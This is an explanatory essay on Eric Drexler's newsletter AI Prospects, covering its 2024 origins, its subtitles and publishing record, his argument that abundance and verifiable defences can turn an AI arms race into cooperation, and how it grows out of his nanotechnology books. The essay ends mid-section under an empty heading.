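# Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects: how it began, what it is for and how it continues his earlier work

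## How and when AI Prospects began

AI Prospects is a free newsletter by the engineer and author Eric Drexler, published on the web and by email through Substack. Drexler writes about what advanced AI will make possible, and argues that it could make cooperation more attractive to rival powers than a race. The newsletter was already online in February 2024, when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre where he worked, was failing but still open. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, and people often mistakenly describe the newsletter as something Drexler took up afterwards.

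### Drexler and the Future of Humanity Institute

Drexler became known for his work on nanotechnology. In 1981 he published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on designing protein molecules as a first step toward building devices to atomic specifications. He presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral work at MIT. He then led a technology roadmap for the Battelle Memorial Institute, with support from several US national laboratories. He later turned to AI, and as a Senior Research Fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute he wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report that treats general AI capability as a growing collection of services rather than a single agent.

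FHI was an odd place for a university. As Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it up in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave to Oxford. FHI's share could pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired researchers from many fields to work on questions that had no settled method, such as the risk of human extinction and the consequences of machines more intelligent than people. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals.

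The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but the two were poorly matched. The faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI, according to its former assistant director Niel Bowerman, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI grew larger than the faculty, attracted more money, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with industry. His staff resented the paperwork, and adopted "the Oxford" as a unit of administrative work after counting 308 emails in the effort to get one small grant into FHI's account.

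The university also had complaints, and both sides seem to share the blame. FHI staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without filing risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's forgotten SIM card. These are small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

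In late 2020 the university froze FHI's hiring and stopped it from raising funds. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the university meant these measures to throttle FHI's work. Negotiations occasionally lifted the hiring freeze, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Donors offered to fund an expansion of an FHI project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

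In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, and he could not contact his colleagues during its investigation. In August it cleared him of holding racist views. Senior staff looked for a solution, including a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, but found none. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. It closed on 16 April. According to Bostrom, the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it, and told him that the email had played no part.

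### Dating the first posts

The best evidence for when AI Prospects began is a post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Near the end of *Links For February 2024* (2024), one of his monthly lists of things worth reading, Alexander praised *Reframing Superintelligence* for how well it had aged and added that Drexler now had a "new AI futurism blog" called AI Prospects. Scene Wiki's *Eric Drexler*, an index to Alexander's archive, dates the post to 29 February 2024. So the newsletter was online nearly seven weeks before FHI closed, and may have started earlier.

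The evidence points to AI Prospects having begun in January or February 2024, though the exact day of the first post is unknown. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of the whole series that was online by the middle of January 2026, Drexler writes that the series "began two years ago". In an early post, *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he gives AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, as a recent example and cites a January 2024 paper on it. The citation is weaker evidence because Drexler edits his posts after publishing them and could have added the footnote later. According to a note in *The Platform*, another early post, he had recently reorganised and renamed the stages it describes.

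The first issue with a firm date is Drexler (2024), *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, emailed on 31 March 2024. A subscriber forwarded it to a discussion group the next day, which preserved the date, the newsletter's subtitle at the time, and the postal address in the footer (Trajan House, Mill Street, Oxford). FHI had moved there after the worst of the pandemic, so the address could mean that AI Prospects was an FHI publication, or at least that Drexler ran it from his desk there.

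The Trajan House address in the footer is evidence of where Drexler could receive post, but of little else. FHI shared the building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and several like-minded non-profits. The same address also appears at the foot of Drexler (2025), *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, which he emailed on 21 November 2025, nineteen months after FHI closed.

One likely source of the mistaken chronology is the front page of *AI Prospects* itself. In July 2025, its list of recent posts went back only to 22 June 2024. A reader who took the oldest post listed for the newsletter's first would have dated the launch to two months after FHI's closure, and could easily have inferred that Drexler started the newsletter because he had lost his institute.

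### What is known of his reasons

No known statement by Drexler connects the newsletter with the end of FHI. The reasons he does give concern AI. In the issue of 31 March 2024, sixteen days before the closure, he describes the "writing project" as an argument that AI has opened "risk-reducing paths to attractive global outcomes". In the newsletter's opening statement, *AI Prospects: Rethinking Our Options*, he writes that people need to understand their options before they can rethink their goals, and that the time for doing so is limited. He revised that statement in June 2025, so it is not a reliable record of his wording at the launch. In the synthesis he traces the series to "a simple observation" that AI will transform what is possible and that the future depends on which possibilities become real. He mentions FHI there only as the publisher of his 2019 report.

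Drexler may have wanted a channel to readers that did not depend on the university, but the newsletter's timing is only weak evidence of this. Although FHI's seminars had tailed off by early 2024 and its director had spent much of the previous year suspended, informal writing was normal at FHI in its good years too. Its staff helped to found the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, when the institute was new and not under threat of closure. A newsletter by an FHI researcher would have been unremarkable in 2010 or 2018, so one in 2024 needs no special explanation.

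### Three subtitles

Drexler has changed the newsletter's subtitle at least twice, which makes citations of it confusing. In the email of 31 March 2024, the subtitle was "Toward Global Goal Convergence". By about December 2024 it was "Toward Global Goal Alignment", according to Reletter's *AI Prospects*, an entry in a commercial newsletter directory. The entry's web address still contains "convergence", presumably because the directory first listed the newsletter under its older subtitle. The newsletter's front page still had "Toward Global Goal Alignment" in July 2025.

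The third subtitle, "Understanding Options in a Hypercapable World", uses Drexler's term for a world in which AI has greatly expanded people's ability to design, build and deploy complex systems. The subtitle was in use by February 2026, when a reader quoted it in a comment under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong.

Two sources seem to contradict this order. A bibliography entry for Drexler's *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024) gives the "Hypercapable World" subtitle and the date 13 August 2024, which would put that subtitle before "Alignment" or alongside it. But the date is the article's, and the subtitle is most likely the one the newsletter had when somebody compiled the entry. The other source is a list of recommended newsletters from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. A copy of that list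 from April 2026 still had "Toward Global Goal Alignment", two months after the newer subtitle had appeared elsewhere. Drexler may have changed the subtitle again, but it seems much more likely that the list was out of date. The short name, AI Prospects, has stayed the same throughout.

He has also renamed at least one article. The March 2024 post on "advanced nanotechnology" appears in the synthesis under a title that ends in "generative nanotechnologies". The change matches his speech. In *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had heard him present design software that autumn, wrote that Drexler now called the field "generative nanotechnology".

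### The publishing record

Every issue has been free. The pace has been uneven, whatever Reletter lists (its entry has the newsletter down as a weekly). These are the articles whose dates are known:

| Date | Article | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March 2024 | *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* | Protein design as a route to molecular machinery |
| 22 June 2024 | *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* | Flawless software, produced quickly |
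| 25 July 2024 | *Security without Dystopia* | Revealing threats while protecting other secrets |
| 13 August 2024 | *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* | How abundance changes incentives for conflict |
| 24 October 2024 | *Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat* | Planning with consistent scenarios |
| 9 December 2024 | *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* | Military and economic strategy |
| 7 January 2025 | *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* | Using capable AI to make AI safe |
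| 24 January 2025 | *The Bypass Principle* | How AI gets around obstacles to change |
| 4 March 2025 | *Large Knowledge Models* | Machine knowledge that can guide decisions |
| 14 April 2025 | *LLMs and Beyond* | How AI systems represent meaning |
| 8 May 2025 | *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* | Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate |
| 22 May 2025 | *Coercive Cooperation* | Pressure as a means to mutual benefit |
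| 9 June 2025 | *Orchestrating Intelligence* | Specialised AI systems working together |
| 21 November 2025 | *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* | Why AI need not have drives like an animal's |
| By mid-January 2026 | *Framework for a Hypercapable World* | Synthesis of the series |

Between June 2024 and June 2025, Drexler published twelve articles, with gaps of two to ten weeks. The longest gap, from 13 August to 24 October 2024, included the launch of MSEP.one, the open-source program for designing atomically precise products that the blogger had seen him present. The launch may explain the gap, but this is a guess.

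Drexler published faster at first. The directory Reletter counted fifteen issues in about December 2024, when the October article was the newest. Only four of them date from June or later, so around eleven must have come out in roughly the first five months. The twelve articles of the following year bring the total to about twenty-three by June 2025. In the synthesis, Drexler gives a total of twenty-seven, which leaves about four for the seven months before it. These estimates assume that Reletter's "issues" are the same as Drexler's "articles", which may not be quite right, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Drexler published often in early 2024, about monthly for the next year, and then less often until the synthesis, where the dated record ends.

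The newsletter's subjects also changed. Drexler's early posts discuss the meaning of the word "intelligence" and what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. In the summer of 2024 he turned to what this capacity might do for software, security and the division of resources. Military strategy and great-power rivalry became prominent from December 2024, and in the spring of 2025 he published technical articles on how machines hold knowledge between the strategic ones. In his November 2025 article he returned to the question he had started with, whether an intelligent system has to be a creature with aims of its own.

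Drexler wrote the synthesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a note at the end, he explains that Claude identified and summarised the core ideas of the series, and that he then guided successive drafts and edited the result.

### His posts since FHI

Drexler stayed in Oxford and kept to the same field. In about December 2024, his author's note in the Reletter entry described him as "a researcher at Oxford", without naming an institution. By January 2026, Forethought's *Eric Drexler* listed him as a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy research organisation RAND, working on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI. Forethought also listed him as one of its research affiliates. It is unclear when he joined either organisation.

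In May 2026, his own biography in AI Prospects, *About the Author*, gave the same RAND Europe title and described the FHI fellowship as a former position. It added that he also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had split off from FHI before the institute closed, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. In June 2026, GovAI's *Eric Drexler* listed him as an affiliate who did research and advisory work on AI and molecular nanotechnology.

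## What the newsletter is for and whom it addresses

Drexler writes AI Prospects to change which options people think they have. In the opening statement, *Rethinking Our Options* (revised June 2025), he worries that states will otherwise keep pursuing obsolete goals based on the beliefs that one side's economic gain is another's loss and that security comes from offensive weapons. He already had this aim in 2018, when he gave a talk at EA Global in London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and urged his audience to work out policies that rival powers could all accept once AI had changed what was possible.

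In the January 2026 synthesis in AI Prospects, Drexler insists that he is not forecasting and says he does not know which possibilities will come about, when, or who will choose them.

### Working backward from success

Drexler uses conditional analysis instead of forecasting. He assumes that the world has reached a good outcome and works backward to what that must have required. He explains the method in *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, which he describes as the cleaned-up fragments of a project he had abandoned. He argues that spectators trace events forward and estimate the odds, while participants start from the result they want and look for its preconditions.

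Suppose a good outcome depends on solving three unrelated problems, each with a 30% chance of being solved. A spectator would multiply the probabilities and get less than 3%, but a participant working on one problem can assume the other two will be solved, because the good outcome is lost anyway if they aren't. For example, someone designing a way to verify an arms agreement may assume secure software, even though it is scarce today. Of these assumed successes, Drexler relies most on control of superintelligent AI, which he says "must be steerable, or nothing else matters".

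This is a reasonable way to decide what to have ready, but it helps much less in deciding how to divide effort between preparing for steerable AI and making AI steerable. A policy could look excellent if AI turns out to be steerable, yet make that outcome less likely. Drexler accepts that military competition will continue in the near term and hopes for a late turn to cooperation. That approach could have this problem if competing developers neglect safety.

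### The argument in six steps

1. AI is a resource. Developers can organise even superhuman capability into bounded tasks that people direct, with no need for an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals over time by choosing its own actions. If this is wrong, governments may not control the capacity that the later steps assume they can use.
2. Steerable AI expands implementation capacity. It speeds up design, production, deployment and adaptation, and each helps the others. Cheaper and more flexible robots find more uses, for example, and those uses supply the data to train better robots.
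3. Greater capacity makes far greater wealth possible, perhaps a thousand times today's. This requires production to speed up along with design, since fast design is worth little if factories stay slow.
4. Nobody can be confident of winning a race to control the gains. The uncertainty comes from the pace and secrecy of AI development, but the prospect of great wealth raises the cost of losing.
5. Implementation capacity can also supply monitoring that reveals threats while protecting other secrets, and defences on a scale that makes attack pointless. Without these, a rich rival is still a dangerous one.
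6. Rival powers then have much to gain together, poor odds alone and a way to stay safe, so their goals can converge. Drexler calls the outcomes they might aim for Paretotopian: every major party ends up far better off than today.

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler gives a rough order for the technical parts. Provably secure software comes first, followed by selective and verifiable transparency, enormous productive capacity, new systems deployed at scale, and finally overwhelming defences. He thinks fast progress could shorten this sequence without changing its order. The order is awkward for his case, because the defences that would make cooperation safe arrive after the productive capacity that could just as well build offensive weapons.

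### What abundance does to the incentive to fight

Drexler made the economic argument in the 2018 talk and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (August 2024), using diagrams of two parties dividing a growing stock of resources. The following illustrative numbers are not his.

Two powers each hold half of the total resources, which could grow from 1 unit to 1,000. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources is worth the same. A power that keeps its half goes from 0.5 to 500 and gains ln 1,000 = 6.91, while one that seizes 90% goes from 0.5 to 900 and gains ln 1,800 = 7.50. If a failed attempt to seize 90% leaves the power with its current 0.5, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 6.91/7.50, or about 92%. With linear utility, where each extra unit is worth the same, the gains are 499.5 and 899.5, so a chance above about 56% is enough.

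Ordinary growth is much less calming:

| Total grows from 1 to | Log gain from keeping half | Log gain from seizing 90% | Success chance needed (log) | Success chance needed (linear) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% | 56% |

The victim's position also changes, because 10% of 1.5 is less than a third of what it started with, while 10% of 1,000 is two hundred times its starting amount.

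However, growth does not reduce the reward for greed. Under logarithmic utility, the advantage of 90% over 50% is ln 1.8, or 0.59, whatever the size of the total. Growth increases what a power loses if a failed bid costs it that growth. If the loser still received 10% of the 1,000, a bid would need only a 73% chance of success, the same as if the total had never grown and the loser kept 10% of it. Drexler's argument counts the risk of losses such as a war that wrecked the factories and forfeited the growth, but a bloodless seizure of control might not forfeit it.

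Drexler recognises some of the trouble with the logarithm. In a footnote he compares doubling a personal income of $100,000 with doubling a windfall of $100 million. The formula values the two equally, but he thinks most people would care far more about the first. If he is right, people favour sharing more strongly than the calculation implies. He adds that leaders must in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion. This condition is demanding because growth to 1,000 in steps of 50% takes about seventeen steps, and a power that looked only one step ahead would face the 41% threshold at each step.

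### When power is relative

The most doubtful assumption is that states care mainly about how much they have, because they also care about how much their rivals have. If a government values only its share, growth makes no difference, and a 90% share is as tempting when the total is 1,000 as when it is 1. Governments do talk about AI in such terms. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power".

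Drexler concedes that abundance does not solve the problem of people valuing power over others, and replies that security needs a separate solution. He argues that a rival's resources threaten a state only if the rival can use them against it, so a state with good enough defences could be safe beside a much richer one. His August 2024 article states this conclusion but leaves the full case for it out of scope. The economic argument therefore depends on the military one, and readers who find the defences implausible have little reason to accept it.

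### Uncertainty, and the temptation to race

Drexler argues against racing first because states do not know what the next AI systems will do, what their rivals have developed or stolen, or how weapons will perform against an enemy that also has AI. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Confidence about the outcome would also be dangerous, because a nuclear power that expected to lose the race might strike first. He suggests that it could explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude, destroying data centres with an electromagnetic pulse without directly killing anyone.

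Drexler puts numbers on the choice in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both try to dominate, each faces an uncertain ±100. He claims that informed, rational states would choose cooperation if they had confidence in each other. (He admits in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".)

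The payoffs alone are not enough to make cooperation the better choice. Against a cooperative rival, domination yields 100 and cooperation 95. Against an aggressive rival, trying to dominate is a gamble, while cooperation brings a certain −100. If the gamble has even odds, and so an average value of zero, each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, in the usual labels, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also uses, the "temptation" payoff is above the "reward" and the "punishment" is above the "sucker's payoff". Drexler's condition of mutual confidence is therefore essential. Monitoring would have to expose a secret bid for domination, and defences would have to defeat it, so that the 100 was no longer available.

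Drexler bases his proposed way out of the security dilemma on a 1978 analysis by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In this dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened. It is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He thinks AI could reverse both conditions.

### Monitoring and defence

States need structured transparency to tell the weapons apart. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues define it in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) as the enforcement of agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

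Their paper is mostly about personal data, but Drexler extends the idea to arms control in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). An AI system could search sensitive records inside a sealed environment and release only evidence of a specific threat. Limits on the number and type of queries would prevent mass surveillance, and investigators would need several parties' permission to look further. He cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites, with controls on how often inspectors came and what they could see.

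Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex and would need to be reliable and trusted by everyone involved. Trask and colleagues warn that an overseer with access to everyone's secrets could misuse them, and they believe the copying of information has no complete technical solution. Copying is especially troublesome for agreements about AI because a copy of a model fits on a few disks and can be hidden, unlike missile silos, which a satellite can count.

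Drexler develops the defensive half of the proposal less fully. His main argument is that with enough productive capacity, and verification to match, states could deploy defences on a vastly greater scale than offensive weapons. In the strategic articles he gives no design for a system that could stop a nuclear attack. He offers as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", which is nearly true by definition, because resources that failed would not count as properly positioned. His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to prevent engineered pandemics, though he admits that this level of intervention immediately suggests dystopian possibilities.

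### Readers who prepare before leaders ask

Drexler does not expect governments to adopt any of this now. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he calls a proposal to reverse current trends unrealistic and asks instead for contingency plans that leaders could take up later. He writes for the analysts, planners and advisers who would draft those plans, including those who shape strategic thinking in rival governments.

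In the synthesis, Drexler describes how an idea might reach decision-makers. An analyst understands it and applies it to a problem. An adviser finds the analyst's work and looks into its source. A decision-maker with better-informed people nearby then asks better questions. When existing policy loses credibility, the alternative is ready, even for leaders who never asked for one.

Most of this plan was already in his 2018 talk. He proposed that people outside official policy develop options through unofficial "track two" diplomacy until a "hard shove" from reality made governments look for them. The options would have to suit both the US military and the Chinese Communist Party. The 2024 article adds a four-stage scenario. First, studies and unofficial talks prepare the ground. Growing uncertainty then forces a reassessment. Next, governments deploy defences and verification together. Finally,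 they settle into a stable balance in which the great powers keep their autonomy. He thinks the change in military forces might take years or only months.

If one side sees the benefits before the other, Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation", the use of pressure to overcome a rival's ignorance, institutional inertia and distrust, without demanding concessions. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, while a warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway. Such pressure would also help people inside the rival's institutions who already want the same outcome. But the rival might see the pressure as hostile, since military preparations meant to encourage cooperation can look just like preparations for attack.

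The newsletter also addresses a wider public. Anyone can read it, and Drexler ends the synthesis by asking readers to share it and "Help make R > 1", the condition under which an infection spreads. This request fits poorly with his view that complex ideas usually become false simplifications when they spread casually.

### Signs of influence

There is little public evidence that the plan has worked so far. Drexler's positions at RAND Europe and GovAI put him close to the people he wants to reach, but do not show that they use his ideas. The team that runs the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reposted Drexler's arms-race article with his permission, but the only comment displayed beneath it is an automatically generated summary. The clearest endorsement comes from a reader in the forum's discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, who had just recommended Drexler's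 work to someone trying to control AI by splitting up its tasks. That recommendation shows influence on AI safety research, but not on military planning.

Official policy has not moved in the direction Drexler favors either. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an AI arms-control agreement, and described the superpowers' race as barely controlled. This is only weak evidence against Drexler's approach, because he expects policy to change late and confidential contingency plans would leave no public trace. For the same reasons, an outsider would have great difficulty telling whether the approach was succeeding slowly or failing.

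### Hard to read, hard to pass on

The fullest response to the newsletter is Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2026 guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*. Cotton-Barratt has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade and admires him, but begins with "health warnings" that the writing is abstract and dense and challenges the concepts readers bring to it. He warns that some readers skim an article and cannot say what it was about, while others reduce it to a simple claim and dismiss that. He recommends reading a whole article quickly to see its shape, then returning to the difficult paragraphs with concrete examples in mind.

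Cotton-Barratt calls Drexler's political approach "strategic judo" because Drexler tries to arrange matters so that the powerful will pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. The guide also lists questions on which Drexler has little to offer: when people would want agents even if other kinds of AI were available, whether the cost of very large models will concentrate economic power, how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong, and what work would be most valuable now. The list also includes the order in which AI's effects will arrive, though the arms-race article partly answers that question.

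He once hoped that other writers could explain Drexler's ideas to different audiences, but now doubts it. He thinks readers have to work the ideas out again for themselves. If he is right, Drexler will find it harder to reach decision-makers, because busy officials depend on other people's summaries.

On LessWrong, where Cotton-Barratt also posted the guide, several readers objected to the synthesis. One thought it read like low-quality machine writing and reported that an AI-text detector had flagged it as substantially AI-written. Another went through it sentence by sentence, complaining of vague metaphors and unsupported assertions. Others pointed to Drexler's own note disclosing how he had used Claude. Drexler had also thanked Claude for its help with the December 2024 article. The disclosure answers any charge of concealment but not the complaints about clarity. The earlier articles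 cited in the footnotes contain arguments for many of the bare assertions, so the synthesis works better as an index than as an introduction. Cotton-Barratt took the complaints as strong evidence that newcomers should not start with the synthesis. He now suggests that they choose a topic that interests them from one of the overviews and read the article on it.

Another complaint was that Drexler ignores the missing questions even when others raise them. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler might see them as a distraction from his main message, or as work that others could do better. On the EA Forum, a critic asked why anyone should listen to Drexler given his record as a forecaster. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was recommending the articles to help readers think for themselves, and was not asking anyone to defer to Drexler.

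## What the newsletter takes from Drexler's books on nanotechnology

Long before he wrote about AI policy, Drexler was separating what is possible from when it will happen. In his books on nanotechnology, he used known physics to work out what machines could do before anyone could build them. He also predicted some dates in those years, which critics of AI Prospects now cite against him.

### What physics can settle in advance

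In *Radical Abundance* (2013) Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. Rocketry is a good example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so a single-stage rocket has to weigh roughly 8.5 times as much full as empty. That is difficult but possible, and extra stages make it easier. The equation does not show when a rocket would reach orbit, and the first satellite did not fly until 1957.

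The method works because an engineer needs only one workable design, and can make it stronger or slower than necessary to allow for what remains uncertain. This establishes a minimum for what future technology can do. It leaves open what the technology will cost, who will pay for the intermediate steps, and whether something else will provide the same abilities sooner.

Drexler had already set out the approach in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he asks what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable. Physical law limits what is possible, while what is achievable also depends on where people start and which paths they can take. The newsletter's conditional analysis starts from what is desirable and works backward.

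### The three books

In *Engines*, Drexler claimed that people would one day build "assemblers", molecular machines that hold reactive molecules in chosen positions so that they bond where the designer wants. Assemblers would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. He expected them to lead to cheap goods, medicine that repairs individual cells, easy spaceflight and terrible weapons.

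*Nanosystems* (1992) contains the calculations, and one of the most important concerns speed. An arm 100 nanometres long can make ten million strokes in the time a one-metre arm moving at the same speed takes to make one, because its stroke is ten million times shorter. It also handles parts in proportion to its size, so it can process its own weight in material ten million times faster. Drexler concluded that a one-kilogram machine containing vast numbers of such arms could make about a kilogram of products an hour.

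In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler reintroduced the idea to general readers as atomically precise manufacturing, with factories instead of free-roaming assemblers. He argued that it could do for physical goods what digital electronics had done for information. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, investigated the technology as a possible source of global catastrophe. It reported Drexler's view that there was stronger evidence for the feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing than for that of "molecular nanotechnology".

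### What carried over

Drexler was already writing about AI in *Engines*, where he separated "technical AI", which would handle engineering problems, from "social AI", which would deal with people. He expected technical AI to transform industry without resembling a human mind. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had won a war-game tournament with fleets no human player would have chosen. Drexler also expected "design-ahead", in which engineers would use software to design molecular machines before anyone could build them. He therefore saw AI as a resource rather than a creature, as the newsletter does, long before the systems he now writes about existed.

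He also carried over the emphasis on defence. Drexler feared that a state with assemblers and fast automated design could overwhelm all the others, and he proposed "active shields", automatic defences with built-in limits to prevent their use for attack. Some would find and destroy dangerous self-copying machines, much as an immune system does with germs. He sketched a tiny sealed laboratory for experiments on assemblers. It would let results out but destroy its contents if anyone opened it. The sealed environment he proposes in the newsletter for searching state secrets would work on a similar principle.

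His political views changed more. In 1986 he thought that a ban on nanotechnology research would fail because small laboratories are easy to hide, and that a ban in the democracies alone would give their rivals the lead. He wanted cautious, cooperating democracies to stay ahead. In AI Prospects he argues that no state can count on staying ahead.

*Engines* ends with ways to prepare for the breakthrough. Drexler wanted "fact forums", where opposing experts would establish what they agreed on, and hypertext publishing, which would let readers find criticisms of a claim alongside the claim. He meant both to help the public argue better about technology. The newsletter's plan relies more on a few analysts and advisers who have options ready for their leaders.

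The newsletter's link between plenty and peace comes from *Radical Abundance*. In a late chapter on security, Drexler argues that states able to make what they need from common materials would have less reason to compete for scarce ones, which would change their interests. He also recognises that the factories that made this possible could produce weapons quickly and in great numbers. The newsletter's Paretotopian argument is more general because it concerns shares of total wealth, whatever technology produces it.

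### Protein design and the article of March 2024

In the issue of 31 March 2024, Drexler returned to his oldest proposal, from the 1981 paper. He had suggested starting with proteins, because cells already use them as molecular machines. Engineers would learn to design proteins, combine them into machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision, and use that machinery to build other devices.

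The first step, designing proteins, took about forty years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. There are twenty kinds of amino acid, so even a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Drexler argued in 1981 that designing a protein could be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because the designer can choose sequences that fold reliably. This was a good argument, but design still proved "remarkably difficult", as he admits in the 2024 article.

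Drexler believes deep learning has removed the obstacle. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and diffusion models generate new proteins by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. He cites a 2024 paper in *Science* that found such methods had "revolutionized" the prediction and design of proteins. That October, the Nobel committee gave the chemistry prize to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold.

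The remaining steps are much less certain. Drexler writes that the chain of developments "remains long", running from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. Each generation would have to make the tools for the next. Proteins are soft and mostly work in water, whereas the machines in *Nanosystems* are stiff and work in a vacuum. Drexler notes under a picture of one such structure that engineers can model it but cannot yet make it. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work goes, but he gives no dates. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) also treats the molecular factory as a long-term goal, while listing artificial molecular machines and folded DNA structures among the things researchers can now make.

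### AI takes over the argument

Drexler opens the article by warning readers that they can ignore these prospects for most practical purposes. He calls it "a heads-up, not a key argument" and writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". Robotics, automated research and ordinary gains in production all expand implementation capacity, as nanotechnology would.

Drexler later softened the warning. In the revised version, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says readers can "largely" set the prospects aside "for present purposes", and he calls the article an "important" heads-up but not a key argument "for now". He seems to be saving nanotechnology for later. In the January 2026 synthesis in AI Prospects, he mentions it only in the notes, where he describes it as outside "current credibility" but within what physical analysis shows to be realistic.

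This distinction between the credible and the realistic is important to his strategy. He refers readers to his article *Toward Credible Realism* for the idea that planners can start with contingencies their colleagues already find credible, and so prepare for realistic ones that are not yet respectable. Advanced robotics is credible today, while molecular factories are not, which is a good practical reason to argue from robotics.

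The strategic argument probably doesn't depend on nanotechnology. In the earlier example of two equal powers with logarithmic utility and thousandfold growth, a grab for 90% was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above about 92%. With tenfold growth, the threshold is still about 80%. Better robots could conceivably produce tenfold growth, so most of the effect would remain without molecular factories.

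### How the proposal became a cartoon

Drexler's caution about slogans comes from what happened to his earlier work. In *When Ideas Round to False*, a newsletter article, he argues that complex ideas lose their qualifications as they spread, and that the simplified version can be false. People may then believe it, or they may rightly reject it and discard the true idea too. The second outcome is worse when it involves experts, because each sound refutation of the simplified version makes the original harder to discuss.

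Drexler's main example of a misrepresented idea is his own proposal for nanotechnology. By his account, he proposed guiding chemical reactions by constraining how molecules move, much as enzymes do. The popular press turned this into building "atom by atom", and then into tiny robots with fingers stacking atoms like toy bricks. Chemists knew that strongly bonded atoms do not behave like bricks, and dismissed the whole idea. Drexler adds that the politics of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, entrenched the rejection. In the March 2024 article, he complains that others "hijacked" the word "nanotechnology" to raise money for research on materials.

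This account is largely convincing about the fingers, but Drexler was more responsible for the misunderstanding than it suggests. He himself promised that almost anything could be built, and he warned in *Engines* about self-copying machines that could consume the living world, the "gray goo" that later frightened people. Even in his 2001 *Scientific American* article, written to correct the misunderstanding, he asked readers to picture a robotic arm taking loaded tools from a conveyor belt. The image is consistent with guided chemistry, but a reader could easily imagine a very small car factory.

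The experience affected how he writes about AI. He offers the pattern as a "template" for much of what he says in the newsletter, and insists in the synthesis that his arguments are not slogans. This helps explain why the articles contain so many qualifications. He does not always follow his own advice, and admits in a note that the title *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* "drops important qualifiers".

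This defence is risky because an author can use it against any critic. Some critics of molecular manufacturing did address the real proposal.

### Objections to the real proposal

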